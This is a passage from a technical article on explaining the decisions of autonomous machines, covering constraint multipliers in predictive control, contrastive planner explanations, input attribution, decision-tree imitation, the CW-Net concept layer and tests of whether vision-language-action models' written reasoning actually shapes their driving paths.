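The box means "at all future moments" and **B** means "the agent believes that". The checker gives the agent every possible combination of incoming perceptions and examines what it chooses. With this method, engineers could prove that the warehouse robot's agent never selects "drive on" while it believes that the clearance is shorter than the stopping distance. Dennis and colleagues applied the method to search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control. They state that such guarantees cover the system's decisions and not their effects in the world.

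### When a limit sets the action

Chemical plants, building heating systems and some vehicles use model predictive control. At each step, the controller predicts the results of possible command sequences, finds the one that best meets its objective while staying within its limits, executes the first command and starts again.

Suppose the warehouse robot uses a one-step version of this. The task calls for 1.5 m/s, but SR-1 currently caps the speed at 1.0 m/s. The controller chooses the speed *u* as follows:

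$$\text{minimise } (u - 1.5)^2 \quad \text{subject to } u \le 1.0$$

The answer is *u* = 1.0, the permitted speed closest to 1.5. To find out how strongly the cap affects the result, one adds the constraint to the cost with a multiplier λ:

$$L(u, \lambda) = (u - 1.5)^2 + \lambda (u - 1.0)$$

At the optimum, the slope of *L* with respect to *u* is zero, so 2(*u* − 1.5) + λ = 0. Substituting *u* = 1.0 gives λ = 1.0. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explains that the multiplier is zero whenever a constraint has slack, meaning that the solution is below the limit. A positive multiplier therefore means that the constraint is binding, so the record can show that the speed cap, not the task, set the speed.

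The multiplier measures how quickly the lowest achievable cost falls as the limit is loosened, which is why economists call it a shadow price. In the example, raising the cap from 1.0 m/s to 1.1 m/s lowers the cost from 0.25 to 0.16. This drop of 0.09 is close to the 0.1 that the multiplier predicts, and the prediction becomes exact as the change in the cap approaches zero.

The speed cap depends on the clearance the robot can rely on. With a reaction delay of 0.3 s, braking at 1.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.83 m of clearance to stop from 1.0 m/s, so a clearance of 0.83 m gives a cap of 1.0 m/s.

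| Reliable clearance | Speed cap from SR-1 | Chosen speed | Multiplier | What set the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 | SR-1 |
| 1.10 m | 1.25 m/s | 1.25 m/s | 0.5 | SR-1 |
| 1.90 m | 1.85 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0 | The task |

The size of a multiplier doesn't show how important a requirement is for safety. If a programmer multiplies the cost function by ten, λ becomes 10 and the robot drives at the same speed. Comparing multipliers is also risky when one limit is in metres per second and another in degrees. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), a method for explaining predictive control, takes the active constraint with the largest multiplier as the main driver of an action. It then checks this with a counterfactual test, removing the action in simulation and solving the problem again to see whether the constraint would be violated. In tests on building climate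 control and a simulated chemical process, the multipliers identified active constraints with 96–98% accuracy.

Reading multipliers works for hard limits. The same method had none to read for a greenhouse controller that only added a penalty to its objective function when conditions left the comfort band, so it relied on counterfactual tests alone. Penalties also weaken the requirement. If the warehouse robot's designers replaced the cap with a penalty of four times the squared excess over 1.0 m/s, the robot would drive at 1.1 m/s, a compromise between task and limit that violates SR-1.

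Even a hard limit can produce a misleading reason. Suppose the aisle has a site speed limit of 1.0 m/s and SR-1 sets the same cap. The two multipliers must then add up to 1.0, but any split between them is mathematically valid. A solver might return 1.0 for the site limit and 0 for SR-1, although lifting the site limit would change nothing. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of a commercial solver's manual, warns of a related problem in linear optimisation, where the usual analysis may mislead if the optimal basic solution is not unique. A careful record would list every limit the solution reaches, including those with a zero multiplier.

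Sometimes no action satisfies all the constraints. *Algorithms for Finding Compatible Constraints in Receding-Horizon Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) drops soft constraints in order of their multipliers, largest first, until a solution exists. The record then also needs to list the dropped constraints, because the solution no longer reflects them. Multiplier size would be a poor way to choose between safety requirements, which need to be ranked by importance.

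Plant operators may also want to know which valve or heater is keeping a value at its limit. *Explainable LP-MPC* (2025) splits each shadow price into contributions from the inputs that still have room to move, and pairs each limit with the one input mainly responsible for enforcing it. Filters that correct a learned controller's command often solve a similar optimization problem, but their shadow prices explain only the correction, not the original command.

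### Planners that trade one objective against another

A planner often weighs several objectives, so no single limit determines its plan. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains such a plan by comparing it with good alternatives. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning model in which actions have uncertain outcomes. In an example from *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), a robot crosses a building and tries to keep travel time, collisions and intrusion into private offices low. Its plan takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions and is somewhat intrusive. The explanation compares this plan with a route that would take only 4 minutes but would have 0.4 expected collisions and be very intrusive. It also gives the planner's reason for rejecting that route, which is that the time saved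 did not outweigh the added collisions and intrusion.

The software finds the alternative by removing travel time from the cost function and adding a constraint that the new plan must be faster than the chosen one. It then minimises the remaining costs. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another. This makes the comparison fair, since almost any plan looks good beside one that is needlessly bad.

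The explanation "not worth it" reflects the planner's weights but doesn't justify them. In another example in Garlan's slides, the planner gives travel time a weight of 0.8, and safety and intrusiveness 0.1 each. A robot with those weights could accurately explain why it took a dangerous short cut. The explanation wouldn't show whether the weights are acceptable, which depends on the safety requirements.

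The user study of this method is more informative than one based on trust ratings, because its questions had correct answers. Participants received a profile of how much they should value each objective and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one for them. They could not see the robot's weights, which sometimes differed from theirs. Garlan reports that the 49 people who received explanations were 3.8 times more likely to judge correctly than the 50 who saw only the plan and its expected results (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is presumably an odds ratio. If half of the control group's answers were correct, an odds ratio of 3.8 would mean about 79% were correct with explanations. People without explanations tended to accept the robot's plan, which is a problem when its weights differ from theirs.

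A robot can't give such a comparison for every step of a long route. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) therefore proposes explaining actions only in critical states, where the choice of action greatly affects how well the plan performs. Garlan's group was also working on letting users ask "why not B?" The planner would then treat B as a constraint and plan again.

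### The MAB-EX loop

A machine that can produce reasons must also decide when to give them, to whom and in what form. A working group at the 2019 Dagstuhl seminar found no reference framework for this and designed one, MAB-EX ("monitor, analyse, build, explain"). Blumreiter and colleagues based it on a well-known loop for self-adaptive software and illustrated it with a driver who must stop at roadworks although the lane ahead looks free.

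- **Monitor:** The software observes the car's position and the answer from the roadworks controller, which refuses entry.
- **Analyse:** It decides whether the situation needs explaining. A refusal in an apparently free lane does, and so would a question from the driver.
- **Build:** It consults an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions, and finds that another car is coming through and an emergency vehicle has registered with priority.
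- **Explain:** It turns this result into a message for the driver, using a model of what the recipient needs.

Blumreiter and colleagues sketched two ways to construct the explanation model. One is a tree of possible causes that experts write by hand, with a condition and a sentence at each node. Engineers can add such a tree to an existing system with little or no change to its code, but it covers only events the experts foresaw. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in freak weather missing from the model, the system can't explain it until someone, or a learning algorithm, extends the model. The other way is to write the behaviour as executable scenarios, each annotated with its reason, for example that entry is forbidden because other cars are passing in the opposite direction. These scenarios can run beside the control software or serve as the control software itself.

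Later work has mainly refined the explanation model. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) extracts the model from timed automata (state machines with clocks). Beyer and colleagues describe two further extensions, one with a digital twin (a software replica of the system) and one with causal diagrams that change at runtime.

Beyer and colleagues call the original framework largely conceptual, with only a partial prototype, and they judge both extensions similarly. They count only 24 of the 105 papers they reviewed as self-explainability, which they define as generating and outputting explanations of behaviour at runtime. Many of the 24 are proofs of concept at most. For a bachelor's thesis, *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, Leue (2025) collected 77 requirements for self-explaining systems from the literature and 21 from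 user stories about a transport management system. The requirements explicitly built into MAB-EX so far did not cover all the user needs.

### Are such reasons faithful by construction?

In the layer that makes the decision, a system that computes with reasons generally reports the one that produced the action. An engineer can confirm this with a counterfactual test. Deleting the belief "person ahead" from the stored state and running the agent again should make the robot drive on. Removing the cap from the optimisation should raise the speed to 1.5 m/s.

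The guarantee holds only if the explanation comes from the same structure that the system executes. Winikoff's algorithm, for example, infers a preference when an agent passes over an available option. But if the program takes the first workable plan in its list, no such preference exists. Winikoff provides a separate node type for these ordered choices, but someone has to label the tree correctly.

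A separate explanation model can also stop matching the running code. Suppose developers increase the distance at which the warehouse robot stops for people from 2.0 to 2.5 m but forget to update the explainer's tree of causes. The robot stops for a worker at 2.3 m. The explainer finds no person within 2.0 m, goes to the next branch whose condition holds, and reports a low battery. The report sounds reasonable and may be grounded, if the battery is low, but it is unfaithful. Using annotated scenarios as the control software would prevent this, because there would be no second copy to update, but it only works if engineers can write the behaviour as scenarios.

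The machine itself also changes. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose giving it a self model, which describes how its components should behave, and a safety model, which contains the assumptions and limits from certification. If a sensor delivers only 10 readings a second instead of the expected 20, the agent can detect the fault and stop relying on that sensor. They say it is an open question how to keep the various models used in verification consistent. If the warehouse robot were travelling at 1.0 m/s and its worn brakes achieved only 1.0 m/s², its stopping distance would increase to 1.0 m. If the controller still assumed 1.5 m/s² and a clearance of 0.83 m, it would correctly report that SR-1 had set the speed, even though the robot was violating SR-1.

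False beliefs are a more serious problem because most of these machines get their beliefs from learned perception. Suppose the robot has a BDI agent, but its person detector has learned to respond to yellow hatching. The robot stops at the hatching, and its trace lists the goal of avoiding people, the belief that a person is 2.1 m away and the plan to stop. Each entry faithfully records what the agent did, and the counterfactual test on the belief would confirm this. But the trace doesn't show that the detector produced the belief in response to paint.

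When a worker steps out where the paint has worn away, the detector reports nobody and the agent chooses to drive on. The property that the model checker proved still holds, because the agent had no belief that anything bad was happening. An optimising controller would do no better, because with a reported clearance of 1.9 m its multiplier is zero and the record shows that the task set the speed. An investigator could tell from either record that the decision followed from the detector's failure to report the worker, but would have to examine the detector's neural network to find out why it failed.

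## Reading reasons out of a neural network controller

A neural network holds no readable reason for a decision, so engineers have tried to get one by scoring the inputs, training a readable program to imitate the network, or rebuilding the network so that its decisions pass through named concepts. All three methods produce something a person can read, but it is much harder to show that it faithfully describes how the network decided.

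### Scoring the inputs

Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For camera images, engineers usually draw these scores as a heat map, also called a saliency map. The method that takes the least computation uses the gradient, which measures how fast the network's score for stopping would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. But gradients only describe tiny changes. If the score for stopping is already close to its maximum, brightening a pixel may hardly affect it, and the map can be almost blank over the object that caused the stop.

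Occlusion covers part of the image and runs the network again to measure how much the output changes. This fails when either of two objects would have been enough to stop the machine. If one is covered, the machine still stops because the other is visible, so both objects score zero.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this problem by testing each input in every combination with the others. The score of input *i* is

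$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is a subset of *N* that excludes input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the network's output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The formula averages the change in output from adding *i* over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose an engineer edits the stored frames from the warehouse robot's stop and gets these results.

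| In the image | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| Neither worker nor hatching | 0.05 |
| Worker only | 0.15 |
| Hatching only | 0.71 |
| Worker and hatching | 0.77 |

The worker adds 0.10 if added first and 0.06 if added after the hatching, so the worker's Shapley value is the average, 0.08. The hatching adds 0.66 if added first and 0.62 if added after the worker, which averages 0.64. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.77. Most of that rise came from the hatching, a fault that the robot's stated reason, "worker ahead", had hidden.

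The example is easy because the engineer already suspected the hatching and treated it as one input. Software that scores square patches of the image would lump the hatching and the worker's boots together. The engineer also had to decide what to fill the space with when removing the worker from the image. Plain grey would give the network an image unlike any in its training data, so its response might be poor evidence of how it treats real aisles.

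### Early tests of heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should then change completely. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map as before because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

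A year later, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined heat maps for networks that play Atari games. It found 46 claims in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence about a network's behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation, but the papers supported only three with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game and redrawing the maps. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps highlighted a gap in the bricks, which fitted a popular belief that the network had learned to aim the ball through such tunnels. If so, the highlight should have followed the gap when they moved the bricks sideways. Instead, its strength depended heavily on where the gap was.

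In Amidar, a maze game, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The experimenters reset the score, randomized it, froze it or made it count down. All four changes made the network play worse, to different degrees, but the highlighting stayed much the same, so it can't explain the network's behaviour. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more as they came closer, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their highlighting.

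Atrey and colleagues concluded that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They also warned against "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the thing under test. If removing the worker from an aisle also removes the worker's shadow, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

### Attribution on control tasks since 2025

These results are several years old and concern image classifiers and simple games. Engineers have since applied attribution to controllers for machines, often to check training. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, to a learned controller for industrial compressed air. Plots show how the score of an input such as pressure varies with the input's value, so engineers can judge whether the controller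 has learned a physically plausible relationship. This could catch a badly trained controller, but it only tests whether the explanation is plausible.

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an attribution method, DeepLIFT, during training. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference and scores each pixel by its contribution to the difference in the wheel commands. The training software then varies the appearance of low-scoring regions and preserves high-scoring ones. The software combines the scores for the two wheel-control outputs into a single map, which shows where the important pixels are but not which way they turned the vehicle. A region can also score high without being a good basis for driving. In the warehouse robot's case, the software would probably preserve the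 yellow hatching.

A stricter recent test used learned planners for vehicle routing, which choose the next stop on a route. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) altered only the stop that the attribution scored highest, and the planner's choice changed in about 47–52% of steps. Three attribution methods did almost equally well, although they disagreed about which kinds of input mattered. An investigator could therefore get a different explanation by switching methods and would have no basis in this test for preferring one.

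The same work repeated the check with random weights, and all the planners passed. For one design, however, altering the top-scoring stop changed the trained planner's choice only about 1.7 times as often as the random planner's, compared with 3.5 times or more for other designs. Part of what the maps highlighted for that design therefore came from the network's structure rather than from anything it had learned.

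For a robot arm, changing an input also changes what the arm encounters next. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated manipulation tasks. They divided each task into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as a separate block. The four inputs were an overview camera, a wrist camera, the arm's own position readings and the written instruction. To find a block's Shapley value, they replaced selected blocks with uninformative data, reran the whole task from the start, and recorded whether it succeeded.

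A task with five phases has 20 blocks, which give more than a million combinations. The sampling method needs 2,688 runs rather than one for every combination. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases. On some tasks, the wrist camera mattered early and the position readings mattered later. A single score for each input would not show this change.

Kim and Park then deleted the highest-scoring blocks and measured how much success fell. They also tested keeping only those blocks. Higher numbers are better in both columns.

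| Ranking method | Deleting top blocks | Keeping only top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from full reruns | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The full reruns were better at identifying inputs the task needed than the immediate change in the arm's action was. In the deletion test, they had no clear advantage over removing one block at a time, and even the best-ranked blocks were seldom enough on their own to complete a task. The rankings also changed somewhat with the replacement data, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 between the mean, grey, blurred and noisy versions.

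This work is careful, but the scores explain why a whole task succeeded, and an accident investigator needs to know why the robot took a particular action. A robot may have stopped at 14:32 because of an input that hardly affects whether it delivers its pallet. The reruns also need a simulator that can restart the task from the same state. Kim and Park used only one model, and they defined the phases from one successful run per task.

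It is also unclear how far SHAP scores can be trusted to show the direction of a feature's effect, which matters when a controller must choose between braking and driving on. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested 116 features inside language models by altering them. The scores correlated moderately with how strongly a feature affected the output (0.26 to 0.28), but had almost no relationship with the direction of the effect. These figures may not carry over to a brake controller, but the test would be worth repeating on one.

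### Training a decision tree to imitate the network

Engineers can train a decision tree to make the same choices as a neural network, instead of scoring the network's inputs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the clearance above 1.4 m?", that ends in an action. Anyone can follow the tests that led the machine to stop in a particular case.

If engineers fit the tree only to recordings of what the network does, small errors in the tree soon steer the machine into situations the recordings don't cover. A standard remedy is to let the tree control the machine in simulation, compute what the network would have done in each situation, add these examples to the training data and fit a new tree. After several rounds, they keep the tree that performs best.

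VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), also makes the tree concentrate on situations where a mistake is costly. It samples each situation *s* in proportion to

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the network's estimate of the total future reward after action *a*. In an open aisle, driving on might be worth 10 and slowing down 9.5, giving a weight of 0.5. Near a worker, stopping might be worth 10 and driving on −90, giving a weight of 100. The tree then trains on the second situation 200 times as often as on the first, and a small tree spends its few tests where they matter.

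A tree is easier to verify because each path through it covers a simple range of inputs. Suppose one path has the rule "if the clearance is above 1.2 m and the speed is at most 1.5 m/s, keep going". The worst case is a speed of 1.5 m/s with barely more than 1.2 m of clearance. The warehouse robot needs 1.4 m to stop from that speed, so this path violates SR-1, and raising the threshold to 1.4 m repairs it. A checker can test every path this way. A neural network also divides its inputs into regions, but it can have far too many to check one by one. Bastani and colleagues used their trees to prove that a player of a toy version of Pong never loses and that a controller balancing a pole on a cart is stable.

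Such proofs apply to the tree, so if the company installs the network and keeps the tree to explain it, neither the proof nor the explanation necessarily holds for the machine in use. At ten decisions a second, a tree that agrees with the network in 99% of decisions would still differ from it 5,760 times in a 16-hour day. The two are more likely to disagree on unusual decisions, which people are also more likely to ask about.

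Even perfect agreement on the test data would not show that the tree gives the network's reasons. Suppose the tree receives the output of the robot's separate person detector and learns to stop when a person is within 2 m. The network brakes for hatching on the floor, but the two agree almost everywhere because people in the data nearly always stand on hatching. The tree would then wrongly attribute the network's stop to the person. If the company deployed the tree instead of the network, the same explanation would be faithful, and the robot would also stop for detected people on bare concrete.

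Deploying the tree has its own drawbacks. VIPER's trees worked from quantities such as positions and speeds, because a reader learns nothing from a test on the brightness of one pixel. A camera-guided machine would therefore still need a learned detector to supply those quantities, with the usual faults of such detectors. Trees can also become too large to read. Those that imitate learned controllers for video streaming can have hundreds of nodes, and a single decision may involve more than a dozen tests.

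### The Concept-Wrapper Network

A concept layer keeps most of the network but makes its final choice depend on categories that people have named. The example tested most thoroughly on a real vehicle is the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the self-driving company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a revised version in September 2026.

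CW-Net fits around a planner that already works. Perception software gives this planner a list of road users, the map and the route, and the planner chooses a path in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the scene into a list of numbers, *h*.
2. A generator proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A second encoder, *E*, combines the scene with each path.
4. A final layer gives each combination a reward, and the car takes the path with the highest one.

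The planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving, with higher rewards for paths that resembled what a human would do. Kenny and colleagues removed the final reward layer and put two new parts in its place. A concept classifier, *C*, assigns probabilities to concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer, *R*′, receives only those probabilities:

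$$\hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{\imath}}, \qquad \hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i \; R'\bigl(C(E(h, \tau_i))\bigr)$$

The rest of the network stayed frozen while the new parts trained on two tasks at once. The classifier had to match labels for the type of scene, and the reward layer had to choose the same paths as the original planner. The labelled dataset contained 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

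In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, every measure of driving performance stayed within 1% of the original planner's. But on held-out data, the concept classifier had a mean accuracy of only 54%. It found 77% of the cases where a concept applied (recall), and only 23% of the cases it flagged were correct (precision). The display can therefore show a concept that is faithful, because the planner used it, but not grounded, because it doesn't apply to the driving scene.

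### Three stops on the test course

The preprint's road tests took place on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver behind the wheel. The dashboard showed the concepts for the chosen path as percentages. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas, and that the planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps.

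In one test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up zone, next to parked vehicles. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car farther from the parked vehicles and turned self-driving back on, the probability fell and the car drove off.

This is the weakest of the three cases as evidence of a cause. The team used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and did not steer the car, so the design didn't guarantee that the concepts would be faithful. Moving the car was also something of a fat-hand intervention, since it changed the car's starting position and its relation to the zone as well as its distance from the vehicles.

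Elsewhere, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with almost the same concept and speed profiles. The difference between the two runs was 1.12 for the concept profiles and 1.6 for the speed profiles, compared with an average of over 200 for random events.

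The test is convincing evidence that the cone wasn't the cause, but it doesn't show what triggered the false concept. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't show why it rates a scene as similar to its examples of stopped vehicles. An engineer would have to go back to attribution or experiments to find out.

The third case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Separate rule-based safety systems had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

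The display was useful here because a concept was missing. Another component had caused the stop, which the display could not explain, so a decision record would also need to show which component issued the brake command. A low reading is also ambiguous because it could come from a planner that ignores cyclists or a classifier that fails to recognize them. The team needed its later analysis to determine which was the case.

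Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth case because the concept turned out not to be the cause. The three cases they selected, all with one planner, show that concepts can help engineers find faults, but not how often a displayed concept would identify the right fault.

### What people learned from the concepts

To test whether the explanations would help other people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three cases online for 120 participants. One group received CW-Net's concept-based explanation and the other a generic one, and everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the generic group, a large difference of more than one and a half standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 1.58).

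The study shows that people revised a false belief when they saw a specific alternative, but they might have done the same for a convincing alternative that was wrong. In all three cases the driver was wrong and the concepts pointed toward the right answer, so participants who trusted every explanation would have scored well. A harder test would include cases where the display was misleading and the driver's first guess was right.

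The published paper adds studies with driving scenes from Las Vegas. According to MIT News, the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do, which is a more useful outcome than agreement with a belief. The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) reports that one study had 9 experts and 30 non-experts and another had 99 people. Predicting a car's behaviour from a scene on a screen is easier than reacting in time at the wheel.

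### Whether a concept means the same to the network and the reader

CW-Net's developers call its explanations causally faithful because the reward layer receives only the concepts. The concepts therefore jointly determine the path, but the one with the highest percentage on the display was not necessarily decisive.

Suppose a car has two candidate paths, and a simple reward layer scores each one by multiplying "approaching stopped vehicle" by −2 and "close to another vehicle" by −1, then adding the results.

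| | Drive on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Close to another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Reward | −2.2 | −1.8 |

The car stops, and the display shows 80% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 20% for "close to another vehicle". The car stops because "close to another vehicle" is higher for the rejected path. "Approaching stopped vehicle" lowers the rewards for both paths equally, so the car would still stop if an engineer set that concept to zero. A driver reading the display, however, would naturally blame the stopped vehicle. To prevent this mistake, the display would have to compare the concepts for the chosen path with those for the alternatives.

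The concept scores may also carry information that their names don't describe, a problem researchers call leakage. CW-Net's training labels describe the type of scene, which is the same for every candidate path, yet the reward layer can rank the paths only if their concept scores differ. Those differences presumably encode something about the paths themselves. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain how concepts with 23% precision reproduce the original planner's driving so closely. For example, a score of 0.62 instead of 0.58 for "close to cyclist" might partly mean "this path turns left", even on an empty road.

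A concept's name can also mislead if its training examples had something else in common, such as the yellow hatching under the people in the warehouse robot's images. If the robot had a concept labelled "person ahead", an engineer could test the label by running the classifier on frames with hatching but no worker, and on frames with a worker on bare concrete. If the score depends on the hatching rather than the worker, the concept needs new training examples before anyone relies on its name.

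## Reasons that a model writes in words

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can write a sentence about any scene, such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", and then output a path, whereas a concept layer can display only the categories its designers chose. Anyone can read such a sentence, and most people will believe it. To test whether the sentence reflects how the model chose the path, researchers have changed the sentence or the scene and checked whether the path changed too.

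### From commentary to reasoning before acting

Early systems imitated human commentary. In 2018, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues trained a network on explanations that people had written for driving videos. Another group used remarks from people who thought aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger. This training rewards a system for saying what a person would say, whether or not that is what caused the machine's action.

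Large language models then made chain-of-thought reasoning practical, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. In driving, the answer is a path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 171 papers on the idea. Early driving methods described the scene, picked out critical objects and derived a plan, all in text. Many newer ones reason with predicted images or maps of occupied space instead, partly because words describe distance and motion only indirectly.

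The chip company NVIDIA makes Alpamayo, a family of VLAs that produce a path for the car and one sentence about the cause of the manoeuvre. IT-Online reported NVIDIA's claim at launch that Alpamayo lets cars "explain their driving decisions". NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B*, describes the text as covering decisions and "causal factors". Developers are meant to use these models mainly to train the smaller networks that run in cars, so findings about Alpamayo may not apply to those cars.

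### How text can reach the path

Manalu and colleagues write the two steps as

$$c \sim p_\theta(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(a \mid c, x)$$

The model first generates the reasoning *c* from the context *x*, which contains the camera images, the car's recent motion and any text input. It then generates the path *a* from both *c* and *x*. The part of the model that generates the path (the path decoder) can therefore use the scene information in *x* directly, so training may produce a decoder that hardly uses *c*.

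Designs differ in how they use the text to generate a path. AutoVLA writes the path after the reasoning in the same sequence, so every word of the reasoning is context for the path. Alpamayo uses a separate decoder, which generates the path from the image features and the language model's internal values for each word. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and condenses the result into a single "planning token", a list of numbers that its path generator receives instead of the words.

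In OmniDrive, the text and the path share only the features computed from the images. The planning component doesn't receive the written reasoning, so editing the text could not change the path. If a separate program comments on a path that the controller has already chosen, the text and the path have no connection. Tang and colleagues warn that when a separate component produces the action, text that looks like reasoning may be a rationalization after the fact.

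### From "it wrote this" to "it acted for this"

Suppose a car writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and slows down. The inference that it acted for the reason it wrote depends on four premises:

1. The text can reach the path decoder.
2. The meaning of the text affects the path, not just its presence or wording.
3. The path carries out the manoeuvre that the text describes.
4. The pedestrian, and not something else in the scene, led the model to write the sentence.

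An engineer can check the first premise by reading the design, but the others need experiments. The premise about meaning fails if a car brakes just as hard after someone replaces its sentence with "the road is clear". The premise about the manoeuvre fails if the car writes "slow down" and accelerates. If the warehouse robot writes "worker ahead" whenever it sees yellow hatching, the sentence may well control its brakes even though the hatching produced it rather than a worker.

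A sentence can name the right cause even when its meaning has no effect on the vehicle's path. A pedestrian may separately cause the vehicle to brake and the model to write the sentence, much as a passenger may shout "pedestrian!" just as the driver brakes. The passenger is right about the cause, but the driver would have braked without the shout. Nothing in such a design keeps the sentence and the braking in agreement, so a correct reason on one occasion gives little assurance that later reasons will be correct.

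### Editing the text

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, fed it back in and generated a new path from the same images with the same random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Swap** inserts a decision from another scene.
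- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- **Negate** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision.

A decoder may react to any change of wording, so they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here *d* is the average distance between corresponding points on the new path and the original one. If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the 0.6 m difference is attributed to the change in meaning.

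For scale, the researchers blanked the camera images, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that shift, calculated from their results. AutoVLA and ORION drove scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and the Alpamayo models drove scenes from NVIDIA's own PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

| Model | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
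| AutoVLA | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| ORION | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text stating a different decision. A false decision moved ORION's path no more than a harmless paraphrase did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on NVIDIA's dataset, so the choice of scenes probably doesn't explain it. Deleting the text hardly affected Alpamayo-1.5, but all three changes of decision did. The largest effect was about 0.64 m, or 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

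Manalu and colleagues' description of the coupling as weak depends on the scale they use. A car that fully followed "nudge right" instead of "nudge left" might move its path by only a metre or so, whereas a car without camera images may drive at a completely different speed or miss a turn. Even a car that followed every edited decision perfectly could therefore score well below 100%. A better scale would be the distance the path must move to carry out the edited decision.

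The images also show the original scene, unchanged. If a truck blocks the left side of the lane, a decoder that uses the images well may not follow the instruction to nudge left. The results are therefore better evidence of how the four models compare than of how much any of them relies on its text in normal driving.

### Removing the object from the scene

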